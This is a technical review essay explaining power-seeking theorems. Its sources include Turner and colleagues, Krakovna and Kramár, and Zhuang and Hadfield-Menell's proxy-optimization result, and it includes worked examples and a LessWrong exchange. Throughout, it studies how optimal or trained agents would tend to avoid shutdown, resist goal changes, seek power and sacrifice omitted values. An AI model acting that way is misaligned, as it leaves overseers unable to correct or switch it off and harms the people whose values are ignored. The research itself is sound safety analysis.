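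In general, if the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. If the first state also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse is false, because in at least one orbit the first state has more POWER than the second more often than it has less. The result covers probability distributions over goals as well as single goals. When rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution in every state, swapping states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member. A result that holds for at least half of that orbit must hold for its only member, which is how the 2021 theorem recovers results of the 2019 kind.

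### Why the proof works

For each reward function under which the agent can do better from L1 than from R1, the proof constructs one that favors the right by swapping the rewards of the left and right sides.

After the swap, the agent can do at least as well on the right as it previously could on the left, because every plan on the left has a counterpart on the right that now earns the same rewards. It can do no better on the left than it previously could on the right, since every plan on the left now earns what its counterpart used to earn. In symbols, with an asterisk for the swapped rewards:

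Right\* ≥ Left > Right ≥ Left\*

So the swapped goal strictly favors the right. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so each orbit contains at least as many right-favoring goals as left-favoring ones.

The pairing does not work in reverse, because the right has an option that the left lacks. The table below shows two goals before and after the swap, with γ = 0.9 and all other rewards at 0. The last two columns give the best average reward per step from L1 and from R1.

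| Goal | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 | Best from L1 | Best from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| A, swapped | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| B, swapped | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |

Goal A favors the left before the swap and the right after it. Goal B favors the right both times, so it adds to the right's total without adding to the left's.

The argument requires only that one set of options fit inside another, whatever the states represent, so the theorem needs no separate notion of resources.

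### Forks in the road

POWER describes how good a position is for goals in general. A second result from Turner and colleagues addresses whether an agent would move to that position. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another. If the agent can reach the states on either path only by taking the corresponding action now, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate. If the agent also cannot return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options, the action with more options is also POWER-seeking. The choice between left and right at the start of the eight-state world meets both conditions.

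On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who needs to buy several things and can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. After the insult, the person could still do all the same shopping, but not with the friend driving. Any plan the person might prefer after the insult has a copy among the plans available after asking for the lift.

Turner admitted the condition is delicate. One set of paths has to fit exactly inside the other, including the order and timing of every step. Randomly generated worlds are unlikely to have this property, and the paper offers no simple description of the worlds that do. Turner and colleagues expect the structured worlds common in reinforcement learning to be more regular. If a robot can move between three similar rooms, for example, its options in one room are a copy of its options in another.

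An action that leads to more POWER than another may be optimal for only a minority of goals if its options do not contain an exact copy of the other's. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post in which Turner corrected his reading of the 2019 results, gives an example. A student can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. Trade school graduates can still go to college. If each career's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the student is very patient, trade school has a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three rewards, and college has 2/3. But two times out of three the best career requires college, and going there directly is optimal. Trade school leads to the college careers a step later, so its options do not contain an exact copy of the college options.

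Rohin Shah, who suggested the college story and became a co-author of the 2021 paper, had noticed the mistake together with another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy. The 2019 proofs were sound as far as Turner knew, but one of the theorems relating POWER to what agents do was partly circular. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* therefore drops the goal of proving that agents seek the future states with the most power, since a powerful state can be too far out of the way. "Tend to seek power" in the 2021 paper's title describes what most goals favor at suitable decision points, and an agent with a particular goal may have good reason to pass up a great deal of power.

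### End states and shutdown

The results about forks hold for both patient and impatient agents, but few worlds satisfy their conditions. Turner and colleagues get a more widely applicable result by considering only agents of unlimited patience. Such an agent maximizes its average reward over an infinite future, so all that matters is where it ends up, which may be a single state or a pattern such as alternating between L1 and L2. Exact timing therefore doesn't affect the comparison, which requires only that one set of end states contain a copy of the other.

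Suppose a patient agent can shut down, ending in state S, or enter a corridor that leads to three end states, A, B and C. Give the four end states four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. The best reward is in S in 6 of them and in A, B or C in the other 18, so entering the corridor is optimal for three quarters of the arrangements. (The start and the corridor have rewards too, but the agent passes through them only once, which makes no difference to an infinite average.)

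The pairing argument can be seen at work in one of the six arrangements that favor shutdown:

| | S | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap S and A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Enter the corridor |
| Swap S and B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Enter the corridor |
| Swap S and C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Enter the corridor |

Each of the six has three partners, which accounts for all 18. A single swap would prove only that at least half of the arrangements favor the corridor, which is all the 2021 theorem guarantees. With *n* end states beyond the corridor, the share of arrangements that favor it rises to *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% for 99 end states. Turner and colleagues suspected that more complex worlds generally create stronger incentives but left the question open. Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, added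 lower bounds under which a larger share of goals favors seeking power when more power is at stake.

The theorem about end states follows the same logic. If one set of end states contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining ones, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. A corollary is that, for any single state in which the agent could stay forever, most reward functions favor ending up somewhere else, as long as there are other such states.

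The corollary is not specific to shutdown. It applies equally to a robot standing still in the center of a room, or staying in any one palace, because there are many other places the robot could end up. Shutdown differs in that the agent cannot leave it, whereas a robot can cross the center of a room on its way to somewhere better. For most reward functions, the patient agent must therefore avoid shutdown altogether.

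The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches Pac-Man now, the game freezes on one final screen. If Pac-Man escapes, the agent can reach thousands of other outcomes, such as dying on a later level or circling the maze forever. Turner explained on AXRP that a goal that rewards dying now becomes one that favors staying alive if you swap its rewards for dying now and dying on level 53. Most reward functions therefore favor escaping the ghost, though few resemble the game's own score.

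The result depends on what appears on that final screen. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked what would happen if every game ended on an identical "game over" screen. Turner replied that an infinitely patient agent would then not necessarily tend to stay alive, because dying on level 1 and dying on level 53 would lead to the same end state. Filan thought this made such agents a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and suggested looking instead at agents that care a great deal, but not infinitely, about the future.

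The paper proves less about agents that discount future reward. POWER changes smoothly as the discount rate approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER for an infinitely patient agent also does so for a sufficiently patient one. Turner and colleagues did not prove that the corresponding action also remains optimal for most goals, and left that to future work.

### The limits stated in the paper

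Turner and colleagues write that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. The theorems apply to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent always knows exactly which state it is in. In most real tasks, the agent cannot observe the whole situation, and even systems that outperform people at complicated tasks rarely learn an optimal policy. Irregular randomness in the world can also prevent one set of options from being an exact copy of another.

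A share of an orbit is also not a probability. The paper acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some members of an orbit are much more likely to be used than others. Whether to count them equally is one of the main disputes between the theorem's supporters and its critics.

The paper's discussion of shutdown goes beyond its theorems. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible. In their model, though, shutdown is a state that the agent enters or avoids through its own actions, just as Pac-Man's moves determine whether the ghosts catch him. Any person who could shut the agent down is part of the environment's fixed rules. Whether a real agent could stop that person depends on facts about both of them that the model takes as given.

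"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" explicitly labels as a conjecture its further claim that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems do not cover competition, because POWER measures one agent's prospects in a world where nobody else makes choices. The paper acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Filan pressed Turner on this point on AXRP. Gaining power does not always reduce other people's power, since someone who invents the computer and sells it can do more than before, and so can the customers.

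Turner described some preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' winnings always add up to the same amount. They measured a player's power by how well that player could do against the others' current strategies. By this measure, two poor chess players each have the power to win every game, since either could beat the other by playing perfectly. Their combined power therefore exceeds the winnings available, and the surplus disappears once both play as well as they can against each other. Turner had no formal result for the case Filan asked about, in which everyone can gain. He still expected an AI to take power from people, because people already compete hard for power and are unlikely to have left easy ways of gaining it unused.

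Turner's own estimate of the danger was much higher than the theorem could support. In his dissertation, he put the chance that AI with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but noted that he did not make the full case there. He had told Filan the year before that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, because it concerns optimal policies and agents that can see everything. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that explains the 2019 version, he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

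Turner set out to remove the restriction to optimal policies first. He and his colleagues had expected their main conclusions to generalize, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the swapping argument to many agents that do not choose optimally.

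## Extending the theorem from optimal to trained agents

The proof that optimal agents tend to keep their options open uses only one property of optimality, which is that if an optimal agent chooses one outcome over another and the two outcomes' rewards are swapped, it will choose the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that many agents that choose badly, or partly at random, respond to such swaps in much the same way.

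### Retargetability

A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing one of its inputs, usually the goal, redirects its choices. Turner and Tadepalli call this input a parameter, θ, which can be a reward function, a utility function or a number. Given θ, the procedure picks an outcome from a set A with probability *p*(A | θ) and from another set B with probability *p*(B | θ). In their simplest example, A contains one outcome, Pac-Man being caught by a ghost, and B contains two, eating an apple and eating a cherry, which he can reach only by escaping the ghost.

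The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if there are *n* ways of rearranging θ that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever θ makes A more likely than B, each rearranged version makes B more likely than A.
2. Each rearranged version is itself an allowed parameter.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The theorem is that in every orbit, meaning all the allowed rearrangements of one parameter,

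number of θ that favor B ≥ *n* × number of θ that favor A

The proof works by counting parameters. Each parameter that favors A has *n* partners that favor B, and the third condition ensures that no two parameters favoring A share a partner. Ties aside, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the orbit therefore favors B. The 2021 theorem is the case where *n* is 1. If B contains 500 separate copies of A, *n* is 500 and at least 99.8% of the orbit favors B.

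Some procedures fail the first condition. A Pac-Man that runs into the ghost whatever its parameter is cannot be retargeted at all.

### Settling for good enough

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and being caught is worth 10 in two of them, 5 in two and 0 in two.

A *satisficer*, an agent that settles for a good enough plan, picks at random among the outcomes worth at least a threshold, here 3. A noisy agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is the outcome's value and *T*, the *temperature*, sets the amount of noise. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man escapes.

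| Value of being caught | Takes the best outcome | Noisy, *T* = 1 | Noisy, *T* = 100 | Takes anything worth 3 or more | Takes the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 68% | 100% | 0% |

The optimal agent escapes under four of the six orders. A little noise makes almost no difference, and a lot of noise makes escape the more likely result under all six. The satisficer is indifferent under four orders, because the ghost and one of the fruits are both good enough, and it escapes under the other two. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the orders also favor escape for the satisficer, but their own figures give one third. The theorem still holds, because no order makes the satisficer more likely to be caught than to escape.

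Every column averages two thirds. These agents distinguish outcomes only by their value, so over all six orders each of the three outcomes comes up equally often. An agent that picked a final outcome at random, regardless of its goal, would also survive two thirds of the time. In this example, the tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require survival and has little to do with rationality.

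Every agent in the table is still competent, since it can bring about whichever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare the random chooser to someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random.

They prove the result for seven procedures, provided that B contains *n* copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged:

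- taking the best option
- choosing at random among the best options when several tie
- taking the worst option
- choosing noisily, with better options more likely
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them
- accepting any option above a threshold
- choosing at random from the top fraction of options, such as the top 10%

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizing* in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing. The proof covers quantilizers that start out treating all options as equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it extends to other starting probabilities if no option in A starts out more likely than any option in B. A quantilizer that started from ordinary human behavior might not meet that condition, since people rarely do some of the things that great power makes possible.

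A more general theorem covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, so it excludes agents that treat some outcomes differently for other reasons, such as a habit of avoiding them.

### Leaving the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*

Turner and Tadepalli analyzed *Montezuma's Revenge* to see what the theorem implies for learning agents. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for AI because it rarely rewards the player.

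The player starts with five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose each move has a fixed reward, and a program gets 100 tries to find the best one. On each try it experiments with probability 0.2 and otherwise repeats the best move found so far. The paper's bound implies that it finds the best move with probability at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If "down" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any of the other four moves redirects the program to that move. The program is therefore 4-retargetable, and at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to learn some other move as lead it to learn "down".

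Suppose that every move except "down" kills the player. If the parameter assigns rewards to moves, most assignments lead to death. If it assigns them to later outcomes, most lead the player down the ladder, because nearly all of those outcomes require being alive. The theorem applies in both cases, so whether it predicts survival depends on what the parameter assigns rewards to. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over moves less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargeting over outcomes.

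In the next case, the reward depends on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Outside the first room there are more locations, possible scores and combinations of items, so far more final screens require leaving the room than staying in it. Here *n* is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that require staying, rounded down. An agent that always reached its favorite final screen would therefore leave the room under nearly all the arrangements of reward that favor either leaving or staying.

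Most of these reward functions would look like noise to a person, because they give unrelated numbers to nearly identical screens. A more realistic reward function adds a fixed reward for each item the player holds at the end. If the four kinds of item have four different positive rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. The first room contains only a key, while a player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. So *n* is 3, and staying can be best under at most 6 of the 24 assignments.

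These counts assume an agent that reliably gets the best result available. For real learning algorithms, the argument is less formal and depends on how well they explore. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, scored zero in the game, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. It couldn't leave the room however the item rewards were rearranged, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021 that explores much better, is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will therefore produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions.

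That conclusion needs several assumptions beyond the theorem. During training, the agent has to discover the outcomes that require power, and a change in the reward has to produce the matching change in behavior. Turner and Tadepalli also assume, and label as speculation, that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals. They exclude the case where every item is worth zero, because rearranging the values would leave the reward unchanged and an agent without a reward signal would tend to stay in the first room.

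The 2022 theorem thus drops optimality but still varies the goal, which in practice designers choose.

### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) take the designers' choice into account by considering only the goals that fit a trained agent's behavior in training. A reward function belongs to the *training-compatible goal set* if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward.

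Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent has learned one goal from the compatible set, with every goal in the set equally likely. This requires an upper limit on the rewards, because no distribution is uniform over an unlimited range. They then put the agent in a state it never saw in training, where it can either shut down or do something else. Training does not determine the rewards of unvisited states, so swapping two of those rewards turns one compatible goal into another.

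The swap they use is between the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to, such as a room. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but the room's reward on every visit. Let *V* be the expected number of discounted visits to the room, with the next step counting in full:

*V* = expected value of the sum, over *t* = 1, 2, 3, …, of γ^(*t*−1) × [1 if the agent is in the room at step *t*, otherwise 0]

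Suppose *V* is greater than 1 and no reward is negative. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be at least *V* times the room's, which makes it the larger of the two. After the swap, the agent gets this larger reward on every visit to the room and would get the smaller one only once by shutting down, so it avoids shutdown. If *n* states have a *V* above 1, there are *n* such swaps, and at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

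For example, suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can either shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. The rooms are 1, 3 and 10 steps away. For a room *k* steps away, *V* is γ^(*k*−1)/(1 − γ).

| γ | *V*, 1 step away | *V*, 3 steps away | *V*, 10 steps away | *n* | Guaranteed share avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 2 | 2/3 |
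| 0.9 | 10 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 3/4 |

A more patient robot has more rooms worth walking to, which raises the guarantee.

The share of goals for which the robot avoids shutdown can be much higher than the theorem guarantees. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is the nearest room, γ is 0.9, and both rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the room's, which happens 5% of the time. The robot therefore avoids shutdown for 95% of goals, while the theorem guarantees only half. The difference arises because the robot collects the shutdown reward only once. If it collected that reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, the two options would be equally good on average and the share would fall to 50%.

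The ban on negative rewards matters for a similar reason. It excludes goals that penalize an agent for every step it stays on, which would give the agent a reason to shut down.

Krakovna and Kramár list their assumptions, including that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Their proof also depends on an unlisted condition, that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, a goal with a large reward in those states could have made its training behavior less than optimal, and that goal would not belong to the compatible set. CoinRun meets this condition if the agent cannot walk from a training level into one where the coin is somewhere else.

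Unlike the 2022 theorem, this result considers only goals compatible with the agent's behavior in training. This makes it harder to object that designers don't choose goals at random, because the random draw now represents how the agent generalizes. But the result still needs a probability distribution over the compatible goals, and Krakovna and Kramár assume a uniform one without deriving it from how training works. They also assume that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, although the paper they take their counting theorem from had dropped this requirement. The result makes substantial assumptions about both the agent's goals and its environment, and Tarsney argues that results relying on either can give only limited support to claims of instrumental convergence.

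### An exchange about ensembles and end states

*Stampy's AI Safety Info* (markov, 2023) announced a batch of explanatory articles written in July, including Jannes Elstner's summary of the theorems, *What are the power-seeking theorems?* Readers of the forum LessWrong then debated how much the theorems show about any particular agent.

A commenter, CarolusRenniusVitellius, objected that the theorems describe an ensemble of agents, each with a different goal, and do not clearly apply to a single agent. Designers select heavily from the ensemble. For example, companies train models on human feedback to make the goals they like far more probable than the rest.

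The commenter illustrated this with a game that lasts up to a million steps. The agent can quit at any step, and each possible goal rewards quitting at exactly one step. At step 436, all but 436 of the million goals favor playing on. A designer who wants the agent to quit then can still reward it for doing so, and the goals that favor playing on don't prevent this.

Elstner replied that the parameter belongs to the training procedure, not the agent, and that the 2022 paper was not about trained agents. But he agreed with the main point about Turner's work, that it shows that choosing at random from the ensemble tends to produce power-seeking agents, which is weaker than showing that a given agent will seek power. Both thought Krakovna and Kramár's result came closer to the stronger claim. The commenter thought a random draw was a more reasonable model of how an agent generalizes than of how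 people choose its rewards, though still not very realistic.

The commenter also doubted that the result would hold if a neural network of fixed size represented the reward function, since the number of possible goals would then not grow with the number of states. Elstner answered that the proof needs only some rewards to swap that the agent has not met in training. A network that assigns rewards to images would qualify, because nobody trains on every possible combination of pixels. The commenter broadly agreed and thought a similar theorem plausible, but pointed out that the existing proof assigns a separate reward to each state.

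The commenter's last objection was that the result depends on the ratio of end states to states the agent can revisit. Krakovna and Kramár assume one shutdown state and many others. The commenter argued that with a thousand times as many end states, the agent would be a thousand times less retargetable away from shutdown, perhaps even if it could never reach the added ones. Elstner did not respond to this in the thread.

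The objection is right about end states the agent can choose between. With 99 rooms and one way to end, the swaps guarantee that the agent avoids shutdown under 99% of compatible goals, but with 100 ways to end they guarantee nothing. The agent might still do better by staying on under most goals, because each ending gives its reward only once. The suggestion about unreachable end states is mistaken, because adding states the agent can never enter leaves the same 99 swaps available. Whoever builds the model partly decides how many endings to count, as with Pac-Man's "game over" screen.

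## The theorem on optimizing an incomplete proxy

The power-seeking theorems cover almost every kind of goal, good and bad. Another line of work examines what happens to the things that a correct but incomplete goal leaves out. Russell (2014) described this concern informally in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell likened this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

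The claim needs the word "often" because an optimizer pushes an omitted variable to an extreme only when doing so improves its objective. Suppose a program runs a factory and its objective includes only output. If filtering the waste water slows production at all, the program will switch the filters off entirely. If filtering has no effect on production, the objective favors neither setting.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the claim into a theorem by assuming that everything people value draws on a common budget. They had presented it at NeurIPS 2020, when both were at the University of California, Berkeley.

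### A human, a robot and a common budget

In the model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world. A state *s* is a list of the values of these attributes, and the human's utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever any of them rises. The human can change the world only through a robot and cannot list everything that matters, so the human gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, all of which the human wants, so its only flaw is that it leaves out the other attributes.

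A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. *C* rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute *i* also has a lower bound, *b*ᵢ.

The robot changes the world continuously, passing only through possible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumption about how it chooses its path is that the proxy eventually approaches its highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

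Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers put only those two in the proxy.

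Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls towards 14.1 as revenue and engagement approach 7.1 and the other two approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots have the same shape, and the human eventually ended up worse off whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

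### The theorem and its proof

A preliminary theorem formalizes Russell's claim. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad.

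The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is as bad as one likes. Optimization is *u-costly* if utility ends up at *u* or lower on every path that takes the proxy to its highest attainable value. (On paths where the proxy only returns to that level from time to time, utility must keep returning to *u* or lower.) The theorem is that these two statements are equivalent:

1. For every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
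2. For every *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on *J* < *L* attributes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimization is *u*-costly if *b*ₖ < *B*.

A *compact* set of states includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, the condition means that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

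To see why the first statement implies the second, consider the set of possible states in which utility is at least *u*. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy value, *p*. From that state, if attribute *k* is above its lower bound, the robot can move a little from *k* to an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy above *p*. No state with utility of at least *u* has a proxy value above *p*, so utility is now below *u* and stays there as long as the proxy stays above *p*.

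For the converse, suppose the set is not compact. Then some attribute can grow or shrink forever without forcing utility below *u*, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least *u*. For example, suppose a human would always accept one more unit of *x* for one less of *z*, however little *z* was left. If a unit of each required the same resources, the robot could replace *z* with *x* forever without making the human worse off.

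In the second statement, *B* depends on *u*, so the theorem guarantees a worse outcome only if the omitted attribute can fall further. The guaranteed loss is therefore limited in any world with fixed lower bounds, and losses become arbitrarily large only across a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds.

### An example with three attributes

Suppose three attributes, *x*, *y* and *z*, share a budget of 3. True utility is ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z*, and the proxy is ln *x* + ln *y*. The best state has 1 of each, which gives a utility of 0. The table shows what happens when a robot starts with 0.5 of each. The last column gives the results if true utility were √*x* + √*y* + √*z* instead.

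| *x* and *y*, each | *z* | Proxy | Utility with logarithms | Utility with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −2.08 | 2.12 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 2.94 |
| 1.45 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −1.56 | 2.72 |
| 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 | 2.55 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.81 | falls without limit | 2.45 |

With logarithmic utility, the human gains a lot while the robot is spending unused budget. Once the budget runs out, the robot can raise *x* and *y* only by cutting *z*. Cutting *z* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy by 0.06 but lowers the human's utility by 2.24. Someone watching only the proxy would see it rise the whole time.

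The example needs a small adjustment to fit the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define utility for all real numbers and logarithms exist only for positive ones. Treating the logarithms themselves as the attributes solves this. If *f*, *g* and *h* stand for ln *x*, ln *y* and ln *z*, utility is *f* + *g* + *h*, the constraint is e^*f* + e^*g* + e^*h* ≤ 3, and *h* can be arbitrarily negative. None of the three can exceed ln 3, or about 1.1, so if their sum is at least *u*, none can be lower than *u* − 2.2. The set of feasible states with utility at least *u* is therefore compact, and the theorem applies. For a utility of −3, *B* corresponds to a *z* of about 0.022. A robot that can cut *z* below that will leave the human with utility below −3.

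The paper also offers an easier test, based on an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much utility rises if a little more of the budget goes to that attribute. The set is compact if three things hold:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero
- *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
- *C* rises with each attribute at no less than some fixed rate

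In the original units, the sensitivity of *x* is 1/*x* with logarithms and 1/(2√*x*) with square roots. Both versions pass the test for positive *x*.

With square roots, however, a robot that ignores *z* altogether leaves the human with a utility of 2.45. This is 18% below the best attainable utility of 3, but better than the 2.12 the human started with. Diminishing returns are therefore not enough for a disaster. As *z* runs out, ln *z* falls without limit, while √*z* falls only to zero, which is too high for the theorem to guarantee anything worse.

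The recommendation system behaves like the square-root version. If each attribute is the square root of the resources spent on it, the sum of the squares is total spending. As long as no attribute can go below zero, the final utility is 14.1, which is 29% less than the best attainable 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this example meets the conditions of their theorem, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when the attribute is positive, and the loss is limited.

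Much of the damage in the logarithmic version therefore comes from assuming that, for humans, no amount of *x* and *y* can make up for having no *z*. This is plausible if *z* is food, but much less so if *z* is variety in a news feed.

### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem also assumes that every good competes with every other, but often they don't. A factory may produce more when its workers are healthy, and a robot told to maximize output would then look after their health even if its objective didn't mention it. The natural reply is that materials, energy and attention are finite. A robot that keeps optimizing will use up the improvements that don't reduce any other good, as it does in the second row of the table, and then only trade-offs will remain.

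This reply assumes that the robot keeps optimizing. In the logarithmic example, the human is worse off than without the robot only once *z* falls below about 0.058, and by then the proxy has covered 98% of the distance from its starting value to its limit. A robot that stopped earlier would have done some good. The theorem doesn't show where this threshold lies in a real case. That is a problem for skeptics too, because people who can measure only the proxy may not notice when they cross it.

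Ngo and colleagues cited the result to support the possibility of arbitrarily bad outcomes, which require utility to fall without limit. Few real goods allow that, but a catastrophe doesn't require it. If *z* is the food supply, a fall to zero is bad enough, and the preliminary theorem already implies that optimizing a proxy that omits food will cause this if the world settles into a stable state. The model doesn't cover whether designers would omit something so important or whether people would let the robot finish.

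The model also has a single human with fixed preferences who gives the robot its goal once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hoped to extend it to several people, uncertain preferences and limited human rationality. They addressed the one-time goal in the paper itself by using the model to argue that designing an objective should be a continuing process.

### Limiting side effects and updating the goal

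One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. If it must keep *z* at 0.5 in the logarithmic example, it maximizes the proxy by raising *x* and *y* to 1.25, which gives the human a utility of −0.25. Every gain in the proxy is now a gain in utility, as long as the proxy ranks the attributes it includes as the human would with the omitted ones held fixed.

The robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to get round this difficulty by penalizing changes to the world in general, as Turner did in an early experiment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected this approach to remain hard to implement robustly.

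Their other remedy lets the human step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone does not guarantee that utility will rise, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The human's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that whatever it takes from omitted attributes goes to the ones in the proxy. If the human then names the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, utility is certain to rise as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. The human names a new set before the world moves too far from that state.

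This guarantee ends when the *J* + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen before the best state is reached. Combining the remedies removes that limit if *U* and *C* have suitable curvature. At each step, the human names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In the logarithmic example, if *x*, *y* and *z* start at 1.25, 1.25 and 0.5, the human could name *x* and *z*. The robot would move both to 0.875, which raises utility from −0.25 to −0.04. Naming *y* and *z* next would raise it to −0.01, and further steps would bring it as close to zero as the human liked.

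To use this method, the human must know which attributes matter most and least at each step, although the model starts from the premise that nobody can list them all. In practice, noticing what has become scarce may be easier than writing everything down in advance. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and it must not interfere when the human changes its goal. In the model, the robot accepts each new proxy, but Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals is a reason to doubt that a real one would.

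Researchers have not settled how much difficulty remains once developers can revise objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write that most known reward hacking is benign and that it is unclear whether scenarios such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They go on to model catastrophe directly.

### Proxies that omit nothing but point the wrong way

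Developers are more likely to give a modern AI system a reward that covers every situation, more or less inaccurately, than a goal that consists of two items from a list of three. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) models this kind of inaccurate reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under this law, training on a proxy in reinforcement learning should first raise the true reward and then lower it.

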